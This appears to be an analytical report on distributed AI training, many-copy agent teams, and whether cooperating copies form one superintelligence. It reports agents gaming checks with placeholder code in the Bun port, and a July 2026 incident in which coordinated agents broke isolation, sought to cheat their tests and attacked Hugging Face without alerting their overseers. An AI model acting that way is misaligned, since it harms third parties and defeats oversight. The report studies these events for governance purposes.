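Google has continued to develop DiLoCo for its own data centres, where failures are as much of a problem as bandwidth. In the earlier versions, all sites must finish a round before any gets the new weights, so one broken site can stop the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects each fragment from the sites that are ready and leaves out the rest. Sites that have processed more text count for more in the average. A crashed site gets a recent copy of the model from a healthy site and rejoins.

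After the first result arrives, the program gives slower groups a short grace period to report while the faster ones keep training. In a test with two generations of chips, waiting for all eight groups kept the hardware usefully busy only 84 percent of the time. Waiting for just one group raised this to 100 percent, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without idle time.

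Decoupled DiLoCo's largest gains appear in simulations of chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the simulation, data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips does useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups. With 2.4 million chips, the figures fall to 40 and 80 percent. The researchers then used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 5 billion parameters on far fewer chips, interrupting training in the pattern simulated for 1.2 million. The model's average score on text tests was 69.8, compared with 69.7 for data parallelism under the same conditions.

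*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes a real run that trained a model with 12 billion parameters in eight groups across four regions of the United States. The groups were connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which, according to the paper, existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was about as fast as in the same run with all eight groups in one data centre.

Google also advertises that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training across the same sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues themselves call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a serious conventional run, and nobody had done so here. Their quality comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, where Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead on text and slightly behind on images.

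### Could developers train a frontier model this way?

Decentralised training runs are still far smaller than frontier runs. By the rule of thumb for training compute, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, eight times as much. When Epoch AI designed its ten-gigawatt run, it put the largest run to date at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times Covenant-72B, and the largest runs have probably grown since. Three more eightfold increases would bring decentralised training to only half of Epoch AI's figure. Colossus 2, working in 16 bits at a third of its full rate, could do all the arithmetic of the Covenant-72B run in about 22 minutes.

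Recruiting more participants would not be enough to close the gap. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, at the same third of full speed, a network would need almost 9,000 groups of eight B200s. In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model. The 2023 experiments tested up to 64 copies, and most of the benefit came from the first eight. Fewer, larger groups would need fast links between their machines, which in practice means a data centre.

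Memory is another obstacle. Every participant in a DiLoCo run has to hold the whole model in memory. At the 12 bytes per parameter that Douillard, Donchev and colleagues assume for ordinary training, a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes, while eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes between them. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a volunteer scientific computing project that had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but its tasks were very different from AI training.

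*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes avoiding this by giving each machine one block of the model and a separate training goal for that block. The paper's best small model reached a loss of 1.36, close to the figure of about 1.32 for a conventionally trained one. However, it was trained on a single accelerator, and tests over the public internet gave worse results.

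Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs. He thought a network of ordinary computers was unlikely to manage one, but that several smaller data centres might. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that companies still want giant campuses even though they are hard to power, which suggests that splitting a run across sites makes it considerably less efficient.

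A large company is much better placed to use DiLoCo than a group of volunteers, because it can make each site enormous and so needs only a few copies. Four campuses would need four copies, and in the tests the penalty for four was already small at 2.4 billion parameters. Google developed most of these methods, but much of the work is public, so its competitors can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest firms to adopt any improvements that decentralised projects make and to stay ahead because they have more chips.

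In Epoch AI's design with 23 sites, DiLoCo would cut the fibre capacity needed between neighbouring sites from 6 Pbit/s to about 2.5 Tbit/s if the sites sent 4 bits per weight and spread each exchange over 24 steps. However, training 23 copies of the model, one at each site, might reduce its quality. In Google's tests on a small model, quality was unaffected with up to eight copies and dropped slightly at 16, though the researchers think larger models and more data would help.

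The saving on fibre is also small, because the network was less than half a percent of that design's cost. If DiLoCo wasted even 1 percent of the compute, the loss would be more than the cost of the whole network. A company that builds its sites from scratch should therefore lay the fibre, unless the permits would take too long.

DiLoCo makes more sense where the sites already exist or the hardware keeps failing. It could also use capacity that is free only part of the time. In one Google experiment, a training run on four groups of chips used up to 12 more groups when they were free, on a simulated day-and-night cycle. The extra chips shortened training by 38 percent with DiLoCo and 20 percent with data parallelism.

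All these runs are for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises on problems, is easier to spread over distant sites because the chips need to update each other less often. The links between sites may therefore matter less as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, although Erdil cautioned Transformer that researchers understand it less well than pre-training.

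## Running many copies of a model on pooled data centres

The second way to pool computers is to run many copies of a trained model. The owner loads the copies onto many groups of chips, gives them different parts of a job and combines the results. Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so the copies don't need to synchronise them. The gain depends on how many copies the hardware can run and whether the job can be split.

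### How many copies fit

Running a model takes only the two operations per active parameter that go into a prediction, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a theoretical rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the chips reach 20 percent of that rate:

computing rate = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

tokens per second = 2 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 10⁸

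copies at 50 tokens per second = 10⁸ / 50 = 2 million

Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, so each copy would write almost 30 times as fast as a good typist. Colossus 2 has nearly 15 times as many H100-equivalents as this example and could run about 30 million copies by the same calculation. If arithmetic were the only limit, Amodei's "millions of copies" could run on existing hardware.

Memory limits greatly reduce the number of copies that can run. Besides the weights, the chips have to hold each copy's context, which is the text it is working with: its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. To avoid reprocessing this text for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. If a model has 100 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache takes about 0.2 megabytes per token. A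 context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, then needs about 20 gigabytes.

Suppose also that the model has a trillion parameters in total, stored in one byte each, and that each group of 32 H100s shares one set of weights. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group can hold the weights and 78 caches of 20 gigabytes. However, the chips must also read the weights and a copy's entire cache from memory for every new token. At 50 tokens per second, reading the weights takes 50 terabytes per second, shared across all the copies in the group, and reading each copy's cache takes another 1 terabyte per second. The 32 chips can read about 107 terabytes per second, enough for 57 copies. The whole cluster could run about 180,000 copies, less than a tenth of the two million.

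With contexts of a million tokens, only about 18,000 copies would fit. Two million would fit only if each copy kept its context below about 9,000 tokens. Engineers can fit more copies or longer contexts by compressing the caches, storing shared instructions only once, or moving an agent's cache to cheaper memory while it waits for a tool. They can also buy more memory, which by May 2026 made up nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same page estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A company would therefore have to take many of its copies away from paying customers.

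### How the copies divide the work

In one common arrangement, a lead agent plans the job and hands parts of it to sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a version that answers research questions. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once and gives each one an objective, an answer format, guidance on which tools to use, and the limits of its task. Each sub-agent searches with a fresh context and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent combines the results and decides whether to start more sub-agents. At the end, another agent adds the citations.

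The lead agent has to wait for all its sub-agents to finish, so a single slow search can hold up the whole system. The lead agent also has to give precise instructions. When Anthropic let it give short ones, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

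Agents can also coordinate by posting their findings to a shared file store or message board. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents shared findings in a forum while working on an open problem in AI safety research. They closed 97 percent of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked for over 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic both ran the experiment and reported the result. The comparison with people also doesn't show whether the forum helped. Testing that would require a single agent to spend 800 hours on the same problem.

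A third method is voting. Several copies answer the same question separately, and the software takes the most common answer. Suppose a copy gets a step wrong once in 1,000 attempts, and the copies' errors are independent. The majority of three copies is then wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million.

Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent, because they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of when teams of agents help, treats some failures as shared by all copies. If each copy fails on 10 percent of questions and half of those failures are shared, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 5 percent. A single agent that thinks for longer does better if its error rate falls below 5 percent.

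Finally, one agent can review another's work. The reviewer usually has a separate context, so the reasoning behind a mistake doesn't influence the review. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a large program. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

### Why agents can work in different places

Agents exchange text, which needs very little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, an agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 1.6 kilobits per second. If two million agents sent everything they wrote to another site, the total would be 3.2 Gbit/s. The 100 Gbit/s link that was far too slow to synchronise a trillion-parameter model at every training step could carry 30 times this much. Distance hardly matters either, because an agent writes only about two tokens in the time a signal takes to cross the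 United States and return.

The chips that run a single copy have to be close together, because they exchange data at every layer. But different copies can run in different data centres, or on computers rented from different companies. An agent can also move to a new site by sending only the text of its context, from which the new site can rebuild its cache. For a 100,000-token context, the text is only about 400 kilobytes, while the cache may be 20 gigabytes. The first premise of the case for oversight is that machines at many sites can work on one job. For inference, this holds without special fibre.

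A more serious limit is how much each agent can read. A thousand agents at full speed write 50,000 tokens per second, enough to fill a 200,000-token context in four seconds. No agent can follow everything a large team writes, so the agents have to send each other summaries, which leave things out.

### Teams compared with a single agent

Anthropic tested its research system on its own set of questions and found that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team found the answer by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched one step at a time and did not find it.

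However, the team also used much more compute. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. Part of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from the use of several agents. Anthropic also measured that gain itself, on a test that outsiders can't repeat.

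Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this advantage. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, the same prompts and an equal budget of steps, which the members of a team had to share. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose results the software simply joins together
- centralised teams under a lead agent
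- decentralised teams, in which all agents discuss the problem with each other
- hybrid teams, with a lead agent and some direct discussion

They tested 260 combinations across nine models and six sets of tasks. The table shows how the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team differed from a single agent's on five of the six sets.

| Tasks | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
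| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which covered system administration and similar command-line work, independent agents did 2 percent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19 percent worse. Each combination attempted only 20 tasks, so the small differences here and on the software-fixing tasks mean little.

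The logs suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, several agents could study news, company filings and other material at the same time, whereas a single agent ran out of steps before covering it all. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

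Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to worsen results where a single agent already solved more than 45 percent of the tasks. Better models might therefore need teams less, at least for today's tasks. The newest models in the main experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, but the ranking of team types stayed much the same on newer models. Their fitted formula picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations not used to fit it, though it explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores.

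Two studies from late 2026 compare teams with a single agent that gets several attempts or more time to think. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had agents check credit assessment memos against six requirements, with either one agent checking all six or three agents checking two each. On the three models whose single agent missed some defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects, and the difference was statistically reliable on two of the three. The team also raised more false alarms. When Liu ran the single agent three times and counted a defect if any run reported it, overall accuracy was higher than the team's, though this comparison was exploratory.

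*PACE* (November 2026) analysed results for four models on two tests at six token budgets. It compared single agents with teams that debate and teams whose members work one after another. With only 100 tokens for thinking, the teams scored 0.077 higher on average, but this limit cut off the reasoning of both teams and single agents. The teams were 0.012 behind at 500 tokens and 0.023 to 0.035 behind from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. In a second collection of results, teams won 42 percent of comparisons against a single agent that answered once, but only 25 percent against one that answered several times and took the most common answer. The 25 percent figure is somewhat unfair to the teams because it compares them with the single agent's best score in any of the experiments.

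### How much time a team can save

A team may be worth its cost because it finishes sooner, even if its answers are no better. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures the time saved by comparing the total work with the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another:

speed-up = steps of all agents added together / steps on the longest chain

Suppose a lead agent takes 10 steps and its four sub-agents, working in parallel, take 20, 20, 30 and 50. The total is 130 steps. The longest chain is the lead agent's 10 steps plus the slowest sub-agent's 50, or 60 steps, so the team is only about 2.2 times as fast as one agent doing all the work. Splitting the 50-step part equally between two sub-agents would raise this to 3.25 times. Splitting only the other parts would make no difference, because the team would still have to wait for the 50-step part.

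Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as the lead agent of a "swarm" of sub-agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested how well it and other models do this. Kimi ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Sub-agents that wait for each other or repeat each other's work add to the number running without saving time. *From Delegation to Coordination* proposes training the lead agent and the sub-agents together, and rewarding each sub-agent for what its report contributed to the result.

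Writing software leaves even less room for large teams, because the parts of a program depend on one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications together. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further, because the agents spent more tokens on coordination. These figures measure token use rather than the quality of the applications, and a better division of the work might change the team size at which each agent uses the fewest tokens.

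### The port of Bun and Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Much larger teams of copies have worked on a suitable programming job. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of a Claude model to translate Bun, a program he created to run software written in JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

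The job was easy to divide because agents could translate each of the program's 1,448 Zig files separately, following two shared documents, one on how to express Zig patterns in Rust and one on how the program manages its memory. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. When the first complete translation produced about 16,000 error messages, the software sorted them by the part of the program they came from and distributed them among the agents. Existing tests with more than a million checks then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one.

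The team still needed a human manager, and Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the main translation, agents that shared a folder began to set aside or delete each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later spread the agents over four folders, with 16 in each. Some agents also got the code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he changed the reviewers' instructions.

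The finished translation passed all the tests, but users then found 19 new faults, which the team has fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a version number in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests the company was shipping the Rust version. His finding does not confirm how the agents produced it.

Bun puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about $10 per agent-hour if all 64 agents ran throughout. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or 11 per second each. They also read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, which takes about as much arithmetic per token as output. Counting both, each agent processed 108 tokens per second, about twice the 50 in the example. A cluster that can process 10⁸ tokens per second could therefore run about 900,000 such agents instead of two million, before memory limits reduce the number further.

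Anthropic runs far more agents than this. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company said that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. If each agent had a context of 100,000 tokens, they would take up about a sixth of the example cluster.

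This is again a company's own figure, and it counts agents rather than teams, so thousands of agents on unrelated tasks would produce the same number as one enormous project. According to Raj, Anthropic said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area of research that the company measured. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such monitors matter because agents can do serious damage, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face.

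### Which tasks gain from more copies

Researchers disagree about whether teams of agents are worth building, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* sets out both positions. Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent uses a given number of tokens more efficiently than a team, because agents in a team work from each other's summaries, and a summary can't contain more information than the text it summarises. Their tests on questions that require several facts supported this. Other researchers have used a team to complete a million-step task without an error by breaking it into single steps.

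The two results are compatible, because the argument for the single agent assumes that its error rate doesn't rise as its context fills up. That may be roughly true for a short question, but it is far from true for a very long task. Even an agent that gets only one step in 1,000 wrong has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and practically no chance of completing a million. If five copies vote on each step and their errors are independent, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 99 percent. But voting only works if someone can specify each step so that a copy can carry it out without knowing everything that came before.

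Large searches, collections of documents and file-by-file code translation meet this condition, so they can gain from very many copies. A proof or design in which each decision depends on the one before gains much less, because the other copies have to wait or work from an incomplete summary. Teams also gain little when a single agent already does well or could use the same tokens to think for longer.

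Comparisons at equal compute budgets understate what a team of copies could do for an owner with enormous resources. They show which arrangement uses compute best, but someone with 180,000 copies might accept a lot of waste to get an answer sooner, or at all. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a hard problem, 180,000 independent attempts would produce about 18 solutions. One is enough if a test or proof checker can recognise it. Without such a check, the owner couldn't tell the correct solutions from the nearly 180,000 wrong answers, and a vote would probably choose a wrong one.

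## Whether cooperating copies would be one superintelligence

Running 180,000 copies of a model puts a great deal of intelligence to work, but does not necessarily create a superintelligence. The copies may achieve little more together than one does alone, or they may be unconnected. Whether they amount to one superintelligence depends on which kinds of superiority the word covers and on what connects the copies.

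### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

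Extra computers do the least for speed, because a copy writes one token at a time and the model's layers have to run in order. If a model has 100 layers and its chips need just one 10-microsecond data exchange per layer, each token takes at least a millisecond. A copy then can't write more than 1,000 tokens per second, however many chips the owner adds.

Doubling the hardware lets the owner run about twice as many copies of a model, but it doesn't automatically improve their quality, since a second copy is no cleverer than the first. To improve quality, the owner has to use the computers to train a better model or to let each copy think for longer.

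Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines all three forms, since each member is cleverer and faster than a person and has millions of colleagues. Linked data centres mainly supply the colleagues, so the scenario depends most on the collective form. This may change, since Bostrom thought each form could eventually create the others. For example, a large enough team of ordinary programmers might design a model that thinks better than any of them.

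### Can many lesser minds equal a better one?

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

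A larger team would not necessarily have played better. Suppose each voter has a 60 percent chance of recognising the better of two moves, and the voters judge independently. A majority of 101 voters then picks the better move about 98 percent of the time. In a harder position, where each voter has only a 40 percent chance, the majority picks it about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. To find a move that most of its members would miss, a group needs a method other than voting, such as having the few who understand the position persuade the rest.

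Large firms have better methods than voting. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone, because it gives each part to people who understand it and specifies how the parts must fit together. The firm therefore has far more breadth than any employee, but somebody still has to come up with each idea.

Firms are also slow compared with the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of an employee who stops someone from stealing chewing gum from a shop, reacting as quickly as anyone would. The company contributed the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out. A firm staffed by fast copies could work them out much sooner.

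Scientists may be a group that has grown without becoming much more productive. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organisation. Another reader replies that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The first reader's numbers come from lists of famous advances, which may leave out much of what modern science produces, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

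The reading guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do at least as well. It can work through the parts of a job one after another, without the messages that group members have to send each other. Groups do benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try several approaches in turn. However, the comparison is of limited use to the owner of a data centre, because adding chips increases a mind's speed only up to a point.

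Many lesser minds can therefore outdo a better one in breadth, but much less reliably in depth. But Bostrom's definition requires the group to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" in many very general fields, according to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. If firms and research communities count as cognitive systems, a million copies that worked only as well as a million capable employees would not qualify.

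### What makes many copies one system

A group also has to be one system before it can be one superintelligence. Five things could connect the copies:

- the same weights, which give them the same abilities and tendencies
- shared memory, which lets each copy use what the others have learned
- a shared goal, so that they all work towards the same result
- one point of command, meaning a person or program that assigns the work and can stop it
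- joint action, in which the copies' contributions combine into one result

The table applies these criteria to a training run, a commercial chatbot service and a team of agents under a lead agent.

| | Training run | Chatbot service | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes, after each exchange | Usually | Not always |
| Shared memory | Yes, in the weights | Little or none | Partly, through plans and reports |
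| Shared goal | One training objective | No, each copy serves its user | Yes |
| One point of command | The developer's software | The company, but it sets no common task | The lead agent |
| Joint action | Only on the weights | No | Yes |

The training run meets most of the criteria, but pre-training only produces a file of weights and does nothing in the outside world. Whether that file becomes part of a superintelligence depends on what it can do and how people run it.

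The copies in a chatbot service share little except their weights, but a flaw in the weights could still make a million copies fail on the same day without communicating.

Anthropic's research system shows that agents can form one system without having the same weights. Its lead agent and sub-agents ran on different models but followed one plan and produced one answer. A shared goal and joint action matter more than identical weights, because without them the agents do nothing as a group. Shared memory and central command help the group keep working together. A group can have each of these features to different degrees, so there is no sharp line between a group of separate agents and a single system.

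Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world, with no rival able to challenge it. Copies could act as one system without being a singleton, as would happen if two rival countries each had a superintelligence. A world government could be a singleton without any AI. The case for oversight only requires that the copies act as one system, whether or not that system could take over the world.

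### The agents that found each other in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and the attack is a difficult test of these criteria. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

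In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, but one of them set up a message board that others soon found. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

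The agents did not all have the same weights. METR estimates that about 95 percent of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board served as a shared memory. After about ten hours, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent didn't have to repeat the work, and other agents could build on it too. But each agent still had its own context, which included only the parts of the board it had read.

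The agents' goals overlapped but were not identical. Each agent was trying to pass its own test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They therefore looked together for a way to cheat that would work for all of them, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the test was scored. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. These agents often had little budget left or considered themselves already disqualified, so they had less to lose than one of them implied by using the word "sacrifice".

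No single agent was in command. The newcomer became an important coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, though its share fell from about 20 percent at first to 5 percent by 11 July. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer, directly or through other agents. Different agents then led the attack.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the group of agents "a sprawling hierarchy", which makes it sound more orderly than it was. The agents did develop rules, including a veto. When one proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. But METR also found conflicts and ineffective coordination, and the main coordinator itself reported too much duplicated work.

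The attack was joint action on a large scale. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined. About 500 agents on the board took no part, but they did not necessarily all refuse. At least one agent decided against joining because it judged the activity malicious.

METR believes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. However, the agents did not find a general way to cheat during the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much their cooperation had helped or distracted them. Much of their effort also rested on the false assumption that the scoring included a check, which OpenAI had not installed, and a thousand agents failed to discover this.

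Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They included all eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply. The group could pass work to a successor, but after losing these coordinators all at once, it had not revived the attack by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

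METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that these copies made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. Even allowing for this, the agents were much more than separate programs. For a few days they behaved like a loosely run organisation, although nobody had set out to create one.

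### Do copies cooperate more easily than people?

Bostrom expected digital minds to have an advantage in coordinating, because duplicates of one mind could have well-aligned goals and some kinds of AI could share memories directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents can exchange information very quickly and that a coordinator could in principle deal with each one directly. A group of agents might then need fewer layers of management than a human firm, where people have different interests and managers have limited time.

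The July incident offers some support for this. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But METR also says the agents may have cooperated because their training had included working with other agents in certain cases. We can't tell from the incident which mattered more.

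The main weakness of the argument is that identical minds can want incompatible things. If every copy wants its own test to succeed, the copies have reason to help each other only as long as one success doesn't prevent another. If only one copy could succeed, they would be rivals. The July incident did not test whether copies would cooperate in that situation, because a general way to cheat would have helped them all.

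Copies can also get in each other's way when they have the same goal, as they did during the translation of Bun. In a large group, a coordinator can't really deal with everyone directly, because it can't read everything the others write. Having similar minds removes some causes of conflict, but the group still has to divide up the work and decide who needs to know what.

### Markets, institutions and a global brain

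Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that a powerful system might consist of many specialised agents rather than similar copies. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, such agents together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single agent does. They use AGI to mean an AI system that can do any task humans routinely do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

Several agents could produce a financial report together, for example. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth hands out the work and writes the summary. A large network of such agents could cover more and more kinds of work, especially if common standards made it easy for agents to find and hire each other. Cost could also favour such networks, because a specialist is often good enough and cheaper than the best general model.

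A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A better program for distributing tasks could make the network much more capable very quickly.

The strongest objection is that general models may improve too quickly for the patchwork to come first. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt performance where a single agent already does well, which gives this objection some support. Specialists might still be cheaper in that case, but they wouldn't add any ability that the best single model lacked. A network could also have very general abilities without being one system, just as a city's businesses can together supply almost anything without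 following a common plan. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both possibilities, since their agents might form groups that resemble firms or only trade in a market.

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that individuals can't. He regards AI as another way to extend human relationships. In his view, digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

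Weyl's examples show that a superintelligence would not need to be a single mind, and that societies have some experience of governing powerful groups. But his definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's. A corporation exceeds its employees in many ways, but it doesn't vastly exceed every other existing system across many fields, and it can't copy its best engineer overnight. It also depends on people who can refuse an order or report it. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 agents in July considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Experience with corporations may therefore be a poor guide to organisations made up of copies.

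In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that the system to watch could extend across much of the internet. Her "global brain" is a network of AI services, data centres, sensors and human users that adapts as its parts respond to one another. People belong to it when they both supply it with information and receive feedback from it, for example through social media. Schneider calls the network "leashed in" if an organisation controls it. An autonomous global brain would form goals and act on them, possibly against its owners' wishes.

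Schneider worries most about networks that emerge from the services of competing companies. Each company can correct its own chatbot, but none has authority over the whole network. She compares studying one AI system to studying a single bird in order to understand a flock. It may be impossible to say where a network begins and ends, since one app can serve several networks at once.

This difficulty is also the main problem with Schneider's argument. If nobody can identify the boundaries of a global brain, it is hard to test whether one exists or to distinguish it from many programs that merely exchange data. She sets aside the question of how to measure integration. She admits she can't say whether a global brain already exists, though she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. Linked data centres under one owner are an easier case, because the owner at least knows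 which machines belong to the network.

### Whom a rule would address

A regulator has to decide whether a rule applies to a model, an agent, a group of agents or the company that runs them. The model would be the simplest choice, since all its copies have the same weights and testing one reveals something about the rest, but such a test can miss what the copies do together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. In July, two models were involved, and some of what the agents achieved probably required a group.

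Rules for individual agents would make it easier to trace who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity that can't be forged and is linked to a legal owner. However, they acknowledge a "problem of many hands", in which hundreds of agents each contribute a small part of some harm and knowing who owns them does not show which contribution was decisive.

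If the copies all belong to one company, that company is the obvious party to hold responsible, and nobody has to decide whether the copies form a single mind. OpenAI ran all the agents in the July test, so a legal duty could have applied to OpenAI even though none of its employees ordered the attack. The same would be true of a company that ran Amodei's country of geniuses across several data centres.

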